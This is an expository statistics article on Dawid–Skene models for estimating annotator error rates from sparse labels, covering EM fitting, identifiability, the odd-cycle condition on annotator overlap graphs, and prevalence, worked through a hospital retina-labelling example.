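# Pooling sparse labels from many experts with Dawid–Skene models

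## The problem of few labels per item and the Dawid–Skene model

The Dawid–Skene statistical model is used when several people or programs have sorted the same items into categories and nobody knows the correct answers. It uses their agreements and disagreements to estimate how often each labeller makes each kind of mistake and which category each item most probably belongs to. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, devised it for patient records, where doctors often disagree and the correct answer may remain unknown. Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, count it among the most influential models for crowdsourcing, the practice of buying labels from many workers. Zhao (2026), in *Modeling Annotator Reliability and Label Noise (Part II)*, was still teaching it at Brandeis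 University, with language models among the labellers.

Suppose a hospital has 600 photographs of retinas and wants to know which show disease. Twelve eye specialists help, but their time is expensive, so each photograph goes to only two of them and each specialist labels 100. The hospital ends up with 1,200 labels and no answer key. If it divides the photographs evenly among the 66 possible pairs of specialists, each pair labels about nine.

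Knowing each specialist's accuracy would help the hospital in three ways. When two specialists disagree about a photograph, a majority vote can't break the tie, but the hospital could favor the one who is right more often. It could also train specialists who miss disease differently from those who report it too often. Finally, it could correct the score of a new labeler that is tested against a specialist's labels. Suppose an AI system classifies 95% of photographs correctly and is compared with a specialist who is right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86 of cases. Treating 86% as the system's accuracy makes it look worse than the specialist, although it is better. If the hospital knows the specialist's accuracy, it can recover the system's true accuracy as (0.86 − 0.1) / (0.9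 − 0.1) = 0.95.

### The model and its likelihood

Each photograph is an item, and each specialist is an annotator, a term for anything that labels items, including software. In the model, the prevalence πₖ is the share of items that truly belong to class k. Each annotator j has a confusion matrix, with one row for each true class and one column for each possible label. The entry θⱼ(k, l) is the probability that annotator j gives label l to an item of class k. A specialist who correctly labels 85% of diseased retinas and 95% of healthy ones has the rows (0.85, 0.15) for diseased and (0.05, 0.95) for healthy. A perfect annotator has ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else.

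The Dawid–Skene model assumes that annotators are conditionally independent, meaning that once an item's true class is known, one annotator's error carries no information about another's. Under this assumption, two good specialists still agree far more often than chance, but only because both are looking at the same disease. The assumption is usually false to some degree, since annotators tend to make the same mistakes on hard items. According to *Working Dawid-Skene example with simulation*, a worked example on a statistical programming forum, the model's probabilities are therefore closer to 0 or 1 than they should be. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, add terms for the difficulty of each item for much the same reason.

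With these pieces one can write down the likelihood, the probability of the observed labels for given values of the unknowns. Take one item and imagine that its class is k. That has probability πₖ, and under conditional independence the probability of the labels it received is the product of the matching entries in the annotators' confusion matrices. Nobody knows the class, so one adds up over all classes, and then multiplies over items:

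L = ∏ᵢ Σₖ πₖ ∏ⱼ θⱼ(k, yᵢⱼ)

Here yᵢⱼ is the label that annotator j gave to item i, and the last product runs only over the annotators who labelled item i. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, whose software package fits the model, set it up label by label so that it covers sparse data of exactly this kind. If specialist 3 labels a photograph "diseased" and specialist 8 labels it "healthy", the photograph contributes

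π(dis) · θ₃(dis, dis) · θ₈(dis, hea) + π(hea) · θ₃(hea, dis) · θ₈(hea, hea)

and the other ten specialists do not enter at all. There is no need to fill in the labels they never gave. The formula does presume that the choice of who labels what is unrelated to the item's true class. Random assignment secures that. Letting specialists skip the photographs they find hard does not.

### Estimating both unknowns with the EM algorithm

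The hospital could estimate each expert's confusion matrix by counting if it had an answer key, and it could use Bayes' theorem to work out the probable class of each photograph if it had the confusion matrices. It has neither, so the expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm guesses one, computes the other from it, and alternates between the two until the estimates barely change.

Dawid and Skene tried their model on the judgments of five anaesthetists. Each read the same standard forms describing 45 patients and rated every patient's fitness for a general anaesthetic on a scale from 1 to 4. The first anaesthetist went through the forms three times, some weeks apart, so there are seven ratings per patient and 315 in total. *Bayesian identifiability and misclassification in multinomial data* (Swartz, Haitovsky and colleagues, 2004) reprints all of them. All seven ratings agree for only 16 patients.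 The first anaesthetist gave 13 of the 45 patients different ratings on different readings. Even if the most common rating were correct for every patient, 52 of the 315 ratings would be wrong.

Patient 3 is a good one to follow. The first anaesthetist rated this patient 1, 1 and 2, and the other four gave 2, 1, 2 and 2. EM needs a starting guess at the true classes, and a natural one is the share of the votes: patient 3 belongs to class 1 with probability 3/7 and to class 2 with probability 4/7. (A plain majority vote, which would put patient 3 wholly in class 2, is another common start.)

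The maximisation step treats qᵢ(k), the current probability that item i belongs to class k, as a fractional count. The new estimate of θⱼ(k, l) is the sum of qᵢ(k) over the items to which annotator j gave label l, divided by the sum of qᵢ(k) over all the items annotator j labelled. The fifth anaesthetist rated patient 3 as a 2, so this patient adds 3/7 of a count to "class 1, rated 2" in that anaesthetist's table and 4/7 of a count to "class 2, rated 2". Over all 45 patients, the first pass gives the fifth anaesthetist a probability of 0.94 of rating a class 1 patient correctly, compared with 0.80 for the second anaesthetist. The new prevalences are the averages of the qᵢ(k) over all patients, which are 0.40, 0.40, 0.15 and 0.05.

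The expectation step recomputes each qᵢ(k) as πₖ ∏ⱼ θⱼ(k, yᵢⱼ), rescaled so that each patient's probabilities add up to 1. The fifth anaesthetist rated patient 3 as 2. On the first-pass estimates, that anaesthetist gives a rating of 2 with probability 0.65 to a class 2 patient but only 0.06 to a class 1 patient, so this one rating favours class 2 by a factor of about twelve. The third anaesthetist's 1 and the first anaesthetist's two 1s favour class 1. The full product raises the probability that patient 3 belongs to class 2 from 0.57 to 0.76. The maximisation step then runs again with the revised probabilities, and the two steps continue to alternate. In the final maximum-likelihood results, which Swartz and colleagues quote, patient 3's probability of belonging to class 2 is 1.00.

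No round of EM can lower the likelihood, and Dawid and Skene call the method "slow but sure" in their abstract. However, it is only guaranteed to reach a local maximum, where no small change to the estimates improves the likelihood. Dawid and Skene pointed out that a different starting guess may lead to a better maximum.

The probability of 1.00 for patient 3 is suspicious, given a vote of four to three. The result for patient 36 is odder, because four of the seven ratings were 3 and three were 4, yet maximum likelihood put the patient in class 4 with probability 1.00. Swartz and colleagues fitted the same data with a Bayesian version of the model, in which a prior distribution keeps the estimates away from extremes. Every prior they tried put patient 36 in class 3, with probabilities between 0.60 and 0.98. For patient 3, their probability of class 2 ranged from 0.43 to 0.89 depending on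 the prior. They suspect that EM had convergence problems, but thin data could be as much to blame. The model has 63 free parameters here, 12 for each anaesthetist and 3 for the prevalences, and only 315 ratings to estimate them from. When Pullin and colleagues refitted the data by Bayesian methods, they estimated prevalences of 0.38, 0.41, 0.14 and 0.08, which puts only three or four patients in class 4. A whole row of each anaesthetist's confusion matrix is estimated from those few patients, and maximum likelihood readily sets entries in such a row to exactly 0 or 1.

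Most of the results hold under the change of method. In the fit by Pullin and colleagues, 40 of the 45 patients have almost no uncertainty about their class, and the most common mistakes are off by one point on the scale. Skene later used maximum likelihood with a larger panel in *Assessment of fitness for surgical procedures and the variability of anaesthetists' judgments* (Wilson, Williams and colleagues, 1980). Ten anaesthetists judged data from 200 patients, and the study placed each anaesthetist on a scale from optimism to pessimism. Accuracy figures alone would not have been enough to do this, because they do not show the direction of each person's errors.

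### Two opinions on one item

The hospital with the retinas does not have seven ratings per patient. Suppose it has two specialists label each photograph and already knows their accuracies, 0.9 and 0.7 on both classes. Suppose also that diseased and healthy retinas are equally common. If the specialists disagree about a photograph, either the first is right and the second wrong, with probability 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, or the first is wrong and the second right, with probability 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. Given that they disagree, the first specialist is therefore right with probability 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07), or about 0.79.

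If the archive grows from 600 photographs to 60,000, still with two labels each, every specialist labels 10,000 photographs instead of 100, and the estimates of their accuracy become much more precise. The standard error on an accuracy of 0.9, measured against an answer key, would fall from 0.03 to 0.003. Without a key the errors are larger, but they shrink at the same rate, provided the specialists share items in a way that makes the accuracies recoverable. The disputed photograph's probability of 0.79 was calculated with the accuracies known exactly, so adding other photographs can't change it; only another label on the same photograph can. A third specialist with accuracy 0.8 would raise the probability to 0.94 by agreeing with the first, or lower it to 0.49 by agreeing with the second.

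The second label does not improve the hospital's best guess. When the two specialists agree, the hospital uses their shared answer, and when they disagree, it uses the first specialist's answer because the first is more accurate. Either way it ends up with the first specialist's answer and is right 90% of the time, the same as with that specialist alone. The second label does separate the photographs on which the specialists agree, where the answer is right with probability 0.95, from those on which they disagree, where the probability is 0.79. It also provides the comparisons needed to estimate the specialists' accuracy. A dataset with two labels per item may therefore be good enough for learning about the annotators and still leave a large fraction of its items in doubt.

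### One accuracy per annotator, and the swap of class names

One response to sparse data is to estimate fewer parameters. The one-coin model, a simplified form of Dawid–Skene, gives each annotator the same accuracy p on every class, as if a biased coin decided whether each label is right. With K classes, each wrong label has probability (1 − p) / (K − 1). Describing the five anaesthetists would then take 5 parameters instead of 60. With two classes, it is convenient to replace accuracy with skill, s = 2p − 1, which is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who is always right.

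A single accuracy for each annotator hides any bias toward one label. Pullin and colleagues also fitted the full model to labels from five dentists who looked for cavities on X-rays. Four were highly accurate on healthy teeth and less accurate on decayed ones, while the fifth was much better on decayed teeth than on healthy ones.

The likelihood alone does not determine which class is which in either version of the model. Suppose we swap the names "diseased" and "healthy" for the true classes in the hospital's estimates but leave the specialists' labels as they are. The prevalences swap, as do the rows of every confusion matrix, and the likelihood does not change. In the one-coin model with two classes, the swap turns each accuracy p into 1 − p and reverses the sign of every skill. For example, specialists with accuracies 0.9 and 0.7 agree on 66% of items, as do specialists with accuracies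 0.1 and 0.3. With four classes, the full model has 24 such rearrangements, all with equal likelihood.

Ignoring the swap can ruin an analysis. For the simplest case, two classes and one label per item, Swartz and colleagues show that with flat priors the estimated prevalence of each class is exactly one half, whatever the labels are, because every plausible solution is averaged with its mirror image. Adding some outside knowledge fixes this. One can require, as Swartz and colleagues do for the anaesthetists, that each annotator gives an item of any class its correct label more often than any particular wrong one. For the two-class one-coin model, it is enough to assume that the annotators are better than guessing on average, which allows a few to be worse.

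A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the kind collected would determine its value, apart from a swap of class names. Swartz and colleagues give an example in which this fails. One annotator labels each item once and uses label 1 for 60% of them. The annotator may be perfect, with 60% of the items in class 1. Every item could instead belong to class 1, with the annotator recognising only 60% of them. Or half the items may belong to class 1, with the annotator giving label 1 to 90% of those and to 30% of the rest. All three explanations predict the same data, so more labels of this kind would not help to choose between them. A Bayesian analysis will still return an answer, but that answer will depend heavily on the prior.

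### Why one label per item defeats plain EM

The problem remains even with many annotators if each item goes to only one of them. Suppose that the hospital sends each of its 600 photographs to a single specialist and runs EM from a majority vote. The starting guess at each photograph's class is then the one label it received. In the maximisation step, every specialist agrees with all the guessed classes, so EM estimates a perfect confusion matrix for each specialist. In the expectation step, these matrices assign probability 1 to the class each specialist chose, which returns the starting guess, so EM converges after one round. Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017) note in *Learning from Noisy Singly-Labeled Data* that with one label per example, EM estimates that all the workers are perfect.

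A better starting point would not help. We can estimate from the labels how often each specialist answers "diseased", but not how often each is right, because no photograph has a second label to compare with the first. Many different sets of confusion matrices fit those frequencies equally well. Khetan and colleagues address this by training a classifier on the photographs and using its predictions in place of the missing second label, which adds information that the labels don't contain. With two labels per item, annotators can be compared with one another, and how much we can learn from the comparisons depends on which annotators share items. An overlap graph shows this, with one node for each annotator and an edge between any two who have labelled the same item.

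## Proofs for experts described by a single accuracy

When two specialists label the same photographs, we can measure how often they agree without knowing which of them is right. In the one-coin model with two classes, that agreement depends only on their skills, where skill is twice the accuracy minus one. Suppose their accuracies are 0.9 and 0.8, so their skills are 0.8 and 0.6. Both are right on 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 of the photographs and both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, so they agree on 74% and disagree on 26%. The difference, 0.48, equals the product of their skills.

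To see why this holds for any two annotators, write the classes as +1 and −1. If an item's true class is g, annotator i gives the label Yᵢ = gZᵢ, where Zᵢ is +1 when the annotator is right and −1 when the annotator is wrong. The average of Zᵢ is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is the skill sᵢ. The product YᵢYⱼ is +1 when two annotators agree and −1 when they disagree, so its average is the agreement rate minus the disagreement rate. It also equals g²ZᵢZⱼ, and g² is 1 for either class. Under conditional independence, the average of ZᵢZⱼ is the product of the two separate averages, which gives

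agreement rate − disagreement rate = sᵢsⱼ

The true class has dropped out, so the rule holds whether 5% or 50% of the retinas are diseased.

One pair provides one equation for two unknowns. A product of 0.48 fits skills of 0.8 and 0.6, but it also fits 0.96 and 0.5. Now add a third specialist with a skill of 0.4. The first and second specialists have a product of 0.48, the first and third 0.32, and the second and third 0.24. If we multiply the two products that involve the first specialist and divide by the one that doesn't, the other two skills cancel:

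s₁² = (s₁s₂)(s₁s₃) / (s₂s₃) = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

The first specialist's skill is therefore 0.8, and the others' skills are 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.6 and 0.32 / 0.8 = 0.4. Two labels per photograph are enough for this to work, because each pair of specialists can label a different batch.

Bonald and Combes (2016), in *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing*, built an estimator on this triangle formula. Dividing by a small product magnifies its sampling error, so for each annotator they choose the two others whose product is furthest from zero. They also show that the method needs at least three annotators who are not guessing. If the third specialist guesses, the three products are 0.48, 0 and 0. The zeros show that the third specialist has no skill, but they leave only one equation for the two unknown skills of the other specialists.

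### The overlap graph and the odd-cycle theorem

Bonald and Combes assumed that every annotator labels each item with the same probability, so every pair eventually shares items. They also assumed that the two classes are equally common and that the average skill is positive. The first assumption often fails for real panels, because experts work different shifts or join for a month and leave. The overlap graph has an edge between each pair of experts who share items. For the hospital's twelve specialists, it has 66 edges if every pair shares photographs, but it may have far fewer.

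A connected component is a group of annotators who can all reach one another by following edges, with no edge to anyone outside the group. A cycle is a route along edges that returns to its starting point without visiting anyone else twice, and it is odd if it contains an odd number of annotators. A triangle is the shortest odd cycle. A graph is bipartite if its annotators can be split into two groups with edges only between the groups, which is possible exactly when it has no odd cycle.

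Ma, Olshevsky and colleagues (2018), in *Crowdsourcing with Sparsely Interacting Workers*, proved that odd cycles are what matters, and they revised the proof in *Gradient Descent for Sparse Rank-One Matrix Completion for Crowd-Sourced Aggregation* (2019). Suppose that the pair on every edge shares an unlimited number of items. Then the skills are identifiable if and only if

- no connected component of the overlap graph is bipartite, and
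- some further rule fixes the signs of the skills.

The theorem applies to the two-class one-coin model with conditionally independent annotators, and it assumes nothing about the true labels, including how common each class is. Because the proof divides by the products, annotators who guess must be removed from the graph before checking for odd cycles.

To prove that an odd cycle is enough, start at annotator 1 and write cᵢⱼ for the known product sᵢsⱼ. The next annotator on the cycle has skill s₂ = c₁₂ / s₁, and the one after that has s₃ = c₂₃ / s₂ = (c₂₃ / c₁₂) s₁. At each step, the expression switches between a known number divided by s₁ and a known number multiplied by s₁. After an odd number of steps we are back at annotator 1 with s₁ = (known number) / s₁, which determines s₁². For a cycle of five,

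s₁² = c₁₂c₃₄c₅₁ / (c₂₃c₄₅)

With skills of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, this is 0.48 × 0.20 × 0.72 / (0.24 × 0.45) = 0.64, which is the square of the first skill. Once we know the size of one skill, we can find the size of every other skill in the component by following edges and dividing at each step. This works even for an annotator who shares items with only one colleague, as long as the component contains an odd cycle.

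Going around an even cycle gives s₁ = s₁, which is true of any skill. No other method can recover the skills in a bipartite component either. Suppose we multiply every skill in one group by some factor and divide every skill in the other group by the same factor. Every edge joins the two groups, so no product changes. No item has three labels, because three annotators who share an item form a triangle, and a bipartite component has no triangles. If the classes are equally common, the frequency of each pair of labels depends only on the product sᵢsⱼ. Each of the two ways to agree has probability (1 + sᵢsⱼ) / 4, and each of the two ways to disagree has probability (1 − sᵢsⱼ) / 4. The original and rescaled skills therefore produce the same distribution of data.

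In their first version, Ma and colleagues doubled and halved the skills, which would turn a skill of 0.8 into an impossible 1.6. The revised proof uses a factor that can be close to 1, and it requires the set of skills being considered to allow such a change. If every expert is known to be perfect, no such change is possible, and the shape of the graph doesn't matter.

In real data the products are noisy, so two odd cycles through the same annotator give slightly different estimates of that annotator's skill. Ma and colleagues therefore look for the skills x that minimise Σ Nᵢⱼ(c̃ᵢⱼ − xᵢxⱼ)², where c̃ᵢⱼ is the observed product and Nᵢⱼ is the number of items the pair shares, so pairs that share more items count for more. Problems of this kind can be computationally intractable, but they prove that plain gradient descent with small enough steps reaches the true skills here if the products are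 exact, all skills are positive and the graph meets the theorem's condition. They also bound the error that noise adds.

The odd-cycle condition predates its use in crowdsourcing. Stanghellini and Wermuth (2005), in *On the identification of path analysis models with one hidden variable*, describe the same rule for factor analysis, where several measured quantities depend on one hidden quantity. They credit Stanghellini with proving it sufficient in 1997 and Vicard with proving it necessary in 2000. In their version, two quantities have no edge between them when their errors are correlated, rather than when nobody has compared them. Likewise, if the hospital knows that two specialists trained together and make the same mistakes, it can discard the product for that pair and still recover both specialists' skills, provided the remaining graph has an odd cycle and the other pairs are independent.

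Mathematicians studying matrix completion, the problem of filling in a partly known table, also found this condition. Here the table contains the products, with a row and a column for each annotator. The diagonal entries are missing because no annotator is compared with themselves, and so are the entries for pairs with no shared items. *Sufficient conditions for bipartite rigidity, symmetric completability and hyperconnectivity of graphs* (2025) attributes the result for such tables to Singer and Cucuringu, and extends it to tables in which each entry is a sum of d products instead of a single product. Almost every such table with n rows has a unique completion if at least (n + d + 1) / 2 entries are known in each row.

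### Four experts in a square, and juniors paired with seniors

Suppose that four specialists, A, B, C and D, share photographs in a square: A with B, B with C, C with D, and D with A. If their skills are 0.8, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.6, the skills of each pair multiply to 0.48. The same is true if their skills are 0.6, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.8. With equally common classes, each pair would in both cases label 37% of its photographs "diseased" twice and 37% "healthy" twice, and would disagree on the rest, 13% in each direction. The hospital therefore could not tell whether A is better than B, however many photographs it collected.

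Other skills also fit. A and C can have any skill t between 0.48 and 1, as long as B and D have skill 0.48 / t. The hospital learns only that each specialist's accuracy lies somewhere between 0.74 and 1. EM will still return four accuracies, but they depend on its starting guess.

Adding an edge between A and C determines all four skills. If A and C also label some of the same photographs, they agree on 82% of them when their skills are 0.8 and on 68% when they are 0.6. The new edge creates the triangle A–B–C, so the triangle formula gives those three skills, and D's follows by division.

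A reasonable assignment policy can cause the same failure as the square. Suppose six of the hospital's specialists are senior and six are junior, and the hospital sends each photograph to one senior and one junior so that an experienced reader sees every photograph. Each of the 36 possible pairs joins a senior to a junior, so the graph is bipartite. If the seniors have skill 0.8 and the juniors 0.6, the data fit equally well with those values swapped, or with all twelve at an accuracy of about 0.85. Going from 600 photographs to 60,000 raises the number per pair from about 17 to about 1,667 but doesn't remove the ambiguity. The hospital can still rank the seniors among themselves, because the ratio of two seniors' products with the same junior is the ratio of their skills. It can rank the juniors in the same way, but it can't compare the two groups.

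Ma and colleagues' theorem is about guessing the true classes as well as someone who knew the experts' skills. The rescaling argument shows that the skills can't be recovered, but this doesn't always make the guesses worse. If each photograph has two labels, the classes are equally common, and the hospital is already sure that every senior is better than every junior, then siding with the senior in every dispute is the best anyone could do. The problem arises when the hospital needs the accuracies themselves, for example to correct an AI system's score.

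The hospital can repair the design by having two seniors who each share photographs with the same junior also share some with each other. These three specialists then form a triangle, which determines their skills and, through them, everyone else's. The hospital could also test one specialist against an answer key, since a known skill turns each of that specialist's products into an equation with one unknown. In principle, twelve pairs are enough for twelve specialists. For example, three could form a triangle and the other nine could each share photographs with one of the three.

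Several other natural arrangements fail. If eleven specialists are each paired with the head of the department, the graph is a star, which is bipartite, so the hospital can rank the eleven but can't tell how accurate any of them is. If the twelve specialists form a ring, each sharing photographs with two neighbours, the cycle is even and their skills are not identifiable, though they would be in a ring of eleven.

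Unequal classes can reveal the specialists' individual skills, but this method is sensitive to small biases. Suppose 70% of the retinas are healthy and the hospital assigns them at random. A specialist with skill 0.8 then answers "healthy" 66% of the time, and one with skill 0.6 does so 62% of the time. These rates are 16 and 12 points above one half, so the skills are in the ratio 4 to 3. Since their product is 0.48, they must be 0.8 and 0.6. However, a specialist who is right about 84% of healthy retinas and 76% of diseased ones also answers "healthy" 66% of the time, with an average skill across the two classes of only 0.6, so a slight lean toward one answer can be mistaken for greater skill. Ma and colleagues assume nothing about the true labels, so they cannot use this method.

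### Signs and separate groups

The odd-cycle formula gives the square of a skill, so it can't distinguish 0.8 from −0.8. An annotator has a negative skill if they are wrong more often than right, perhaps because they misread the instructions. Suppose the pairwise products of three annotators' skills are 0.48, −0.32 and −0.24. The sizes of their skills are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, as before, but the third annotator now disagrees with each of the others more often than not. Their skills are either 0.8, 0.6 and −0.4 or −0.8, −0.6 and 0.4. Comparing the annotators' labels can't determine which, because reversing the sign of every skill is equivalent to swapping the class names.

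Ma and colleagues choose between the two by assuming that the skills have a positive sum. They provisionally treat one annotator as better than guessing, give each neighbour the sign that the product requires, and continue until everyone has a sign. If the sum of the skills is then negative, they reverse all the signs. In the example, the two possible sums are 1.0 and −1.0, so the third annotator is the unreliable one. Bonald and Combes make the same assumption but find each sign separately, by adding the annotator's squared skill to all of that annotator's products. For the third annotator this gives 0.16 − 0.32 − 0.24 = −0.40, so the skill is negative. Their method needs a product for every pair of annotators, whereas Ma and colleagues' method needs only a connected graph.

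The assumption is mild for qualified experts but riskier for anonymous crowds, and the labels can't confirm it. If it is false, every estimated skill has the wrong sign. When Ma and colleagues simulated workers whose skills were mostly negative, their method got about 97% of the labels wrong. *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion* (2020) considers a different threat, workers who don't follow the model at all and corrupt some of the products.

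If the overlap graph has several components, each needs its own odd cycle and its own sign rule. Suppose the hospital's day and night shifts never share a photograph, but each shift contains a triangle. The triangles determine actual accuracies, so the hospital can compare a day specialist with a night specialist even though no chain of shared photographs connects them. But assuming that the total net skill across both shifts is positive doesn't settle the signs. If the day shift has a net skill of 2.0 and the night shift −0.5, the total is 1.5. Reversing the night shift's signs gives 2.5, which is also positive. Net skill therefore has to be positive within each shift. A few photographs shared between the shifts would join them into one component, and a single odd cycle in either shift would then be enough for both.

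### Several classes with equal error rates

The results carry over to the one-coin model with K classes, where errors spread evenly over the wrong labels. Ma and colleagues redefine skill as s = (Kp − 1) / (K − 1), which is still 0 for guessing and 1 for perfection. If two annotators agree on a share a of their items, then

(Ka − 1) / (K − 1) = sᵢsⱼ

With four classes, accuracies of 0.85 and 0.7 correspond to skills of 0.8 and 0.6. Two annotators with these accuracies are both right on 0.595 of the items and make the same mistake on 0.15 × 0.3 / 3 = 0.015, so they agree on 0.61. The formula gives (4 × 0.61 − 1) / 3 = 0.48, which is the product of their skills. The triangle formula and the walk round an odd cycle then work as they do for two classes.

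Having more than two classes also helps determine the signs of the skills. An annotator who is never right has the lowest possible skill, −1 / (K − 1), which is −1/3 with four classes. With four classes, a skill of magnitude 0.8 must therefore be positive, and its sign determines the signs of the other skills in the component. One annotator with an accuracy above 2/K, which is one half for four classes, is enough to determine all the signs in a component.

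For weaker annotators, Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, recover the signs of the skills from items with three labels. For example, if three annotators are each right 60% of the time on three classes, each pair agrees on 44% of the items. If they are each right only one time in fifteen, each pair also agrees on 44%, because their skills are −0.4 instead of 0.4 and the product of two skills is the same. But all three give the same label to 23.2% of the items in the first case and 20.4% in the second. In general, let xᵢ(v) be 1 − 1/K if annotator i chose label v and −1/K if not. The sum of xᵢxⱼ over labels, averaged over items, is sᵢsⱼ(K − 1) / K, and the same average for xᵢxⱼxₕ is sᵢsⱼsₕ(K − 1)(K − 2) / K². Dividing the triple average by the pair average gives sₕ(K − 2) / K, which has the same sign as sₕ when K is greater than 2. When K is 2 the triple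 average is zero, so two-class data need an outside rule to determine the signs.

The guarantee covers any group with at least three experts whose accuracy differs from 1/K, even if all of them are worse than guessing. It assumes a fixed list of options, unlimited data and independent errors, and a fit to real data can still go wrong. Rozza and colleagues used EM to combine nine small language models on 1,560 questions, using the answers the models gave as the list of options. When each model gave one answer, every split of the data had a solution that fitted better than the one they used, but this better-fitting solution treated the strongest models as unreliable and got only about 9% of the questions right.

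When classes have a natural order, errors also rarely spread evenly over the wrong labels. For example, when Dawid and Skene's anaesthetists made mistakes, they were most often off by one point. Two anaesthetists who misjudge the same patient are therefore more likely to choose the same wrong rating than the formula assumes, and this extra agreement makes them look more skilled than they are.

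## Proofs for experts described by a full confusion matrix

A cautious eye specialist might catch 90% of diseased retinas but raise a false alarm on 20% of healthy ones. The specialist's sensitivity, the share of diseased retinas caught, is then 0.90, and the specificity, the share of healthy retinas cleared, is 0.80. With two classes, these two numbers determine the whole confusion matrix. The one-coin model requires them to be equal. If they can differ, photographs with at most two labels each leave one number undetermined, even if every pair of specialists labels an unlimited number of the same photographs.

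### One number short

Let aⱼ be specialist j's sensitivity, bⱼ the specificity and π the prevalence of disease. The share of photographs that the specialist calls diseased is

mⱼ = πaⱼ + (1 − π)(1 − bⱼ)

The specialist answers "diseased" with probability aⱼ for a diseased retina and 1 − bⱼ for a healthy one. The difference between these probabilities, sⱼ = aⱼ + bⱼ − 1, is the specialist's skill averaged over the two classes. It equals the one-coin skill when aⱼ = bⱼ.

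For two specialists, let cᵢⱼ be the covariance of their answers, which is the share of photographs that both call diseased minus the product mᵢmⱼ. Under conditional independence,

cᵢⱼ = π(1 − π)sᵢsⱼ = uᵢuⱼ, where uⱼ = sⱼ√(π(1 − π))

This is the same product form as in the one-coin model, so an odd cycle in the overlap graph determines every uⱼ. It does not determine the skills, because each uⱼ also depends on the prevalence.

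M specialists and the prevalence make 2M + 1 unknowns. The labels supply M rates mⱼ and M numbers uⱼ. There are many more covariances than that, but they are all products of the same M numbers, so extra pairs add no further equations. Nor is there anything else in the data to use, since a pair's two-by-two co-occurrence table has only three free entries, and mᵢ, mⱼ and cᵢⱼ fix all three. We can pick a prevalence and solve for the rest:

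aⱼ = mⱼ + uⱼ√((1 − π) / π)

bⱼ = 1 − mⱼ + uⱼ√(π / (1 − π))

Every choice of π that keeps these values between 0 and 1 reproduces all the pairwise tables exactly. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, proved an equivalent pair of formulas for groups of classifiers.

Suppose that three specialists each have sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.80, and that 30% of the retinas are diseased. Each specialist then calls 41% of the photographs diseased. Each pair agrees on "diseased" for 27.1% of its photographs and on "healthy" for 45.1%, and disagrees on 13.9% in each direction. The covariance is 0.271 − 0.41² = 0.1029, so u is about 0.321. The following explanations all fit these tables perfectly:

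| Prevalence | Sensitivity | Specificity | Diseased share of photographs on which a pair disagrees | Photographs that all three would call diseased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.23 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0% | 23.8% |
| 0.30 (true) | 0.90 | 0.80 | 19% | 22.4% |
| 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 46% | 20.9% |
| 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 71% | 19.5% |
| 0.62 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 100% | 17.9% |

The first and last rows are the limits on π. Sensitivity can't exceed 1, so π ≥ u² / (u² + (1 − m)²) = 0.1029 / 0.451, or about 0.23. Specificity can't exceed 1 either, so π ≤ m² / (m² + u²) = 0.1681 / 0.271, or about 0.62.

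The fourth column matters most to the hospital. When two of these specialists disagree about a photograph, the data are compatible with any probability of disease from 0 to 1. The hospital can still rank its specialists by average skill, because uᵢ / uⱼ equals sᵢ / sⱼ whatever the prevalence. Overall accuracy, πa + (1 − π)b, also stays between 0.79 and 0.83 across the whole range.

The one-coin model fits the same tables exactly, with an accuracy of 0.833 on both classes and a prevalence of 0.365. A perfect fit to two-label data is therefore no evidence that the specialists' sensitivity and specificity are equal.

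### Known prevalence and known answers

If the hospital knows the prevalence from another source, the two formulas give every sensitivity and specificity directly. Jaffe and colleagues point to epidemiology, where health authorities often know how common a disease is. But the formulas need the prevalence among the photographs, and a clinic's patients are usually sicker than the public. An error of one percentage point in π moves the estimated sensitivity by about s / (2π) points in the opposite direction. In the example, that is 0.7 / 0.6, or about 1.2 points, but it would be 7 points if 5% of the retinas were diseased.

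A small answer key can do the same job. Suppose the hospital tests one specialist on retinas that it knows to be diseased, and so learns that specialist's sensitivity a. Rearranging the first formula gives

π = u² / (u² + (a − m)²)

With a = 0.90, this is 0.1029 / (0.1029 + 0.2401) = 0.30. The prevalence then determines the sensitivity and specificity of everyone else in the same component of the overlap graph, including specialists who didn't take the test. If the test used 100 retinas, the specialist's score would typically be off by about 0.03, and the estimated prevalence would fall between 0.28 and 0.33. The test retinas must be ordinary ones, because textbook cases would raise the specialist's score and lower the estimated prevalence.

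### Two groups of items with different prevalence

Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed how to estimate error rates from two labels per item without outside knowledge of the prevalence. They split the items into two groups with different disease prevalences and assume that each test has the same error rates in both. There are six unknowns, namely two error rates for each test and one prevalence for each group. Each group's two-by-two table supplies three independent numbers, so the two tables give six equations.

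To see why the equations can be solved, let the groups have prevalences π and π′ and covariances c and c′. From the first group to the second, annotator j's rate of "diseased" answers rises by Δⱼ = (π′ − π)sⱼ. Dividing each covariance by Δ₁Δ₂ cancels the skills:

c / (Δ₁Δ₂) = π(1 − π) / (π′ − π)²

c′ / (Δ₁Δ₂) = π′(1 − π′) / (π′ − π)²

These two equations in two unknowns have one solution, apart from swapping the class names. Suppose the hospital separates its photographs into a screening group, where 10% of retinas are diseased, and a clinic group, where 50% are. Two of the specialists from the example would each call 27% of the first group and 55% of the second diseased, and the covariances between their labels would be 0.0441 and 0.1225. The left-hand sides are then 0.5625 and 1.5625, and prevalences of 0.10 and 0.50 satisfy both equations. If the groups have the same prevalence, Δ₁ and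 Δ₂ are zero and the second group adds no information.

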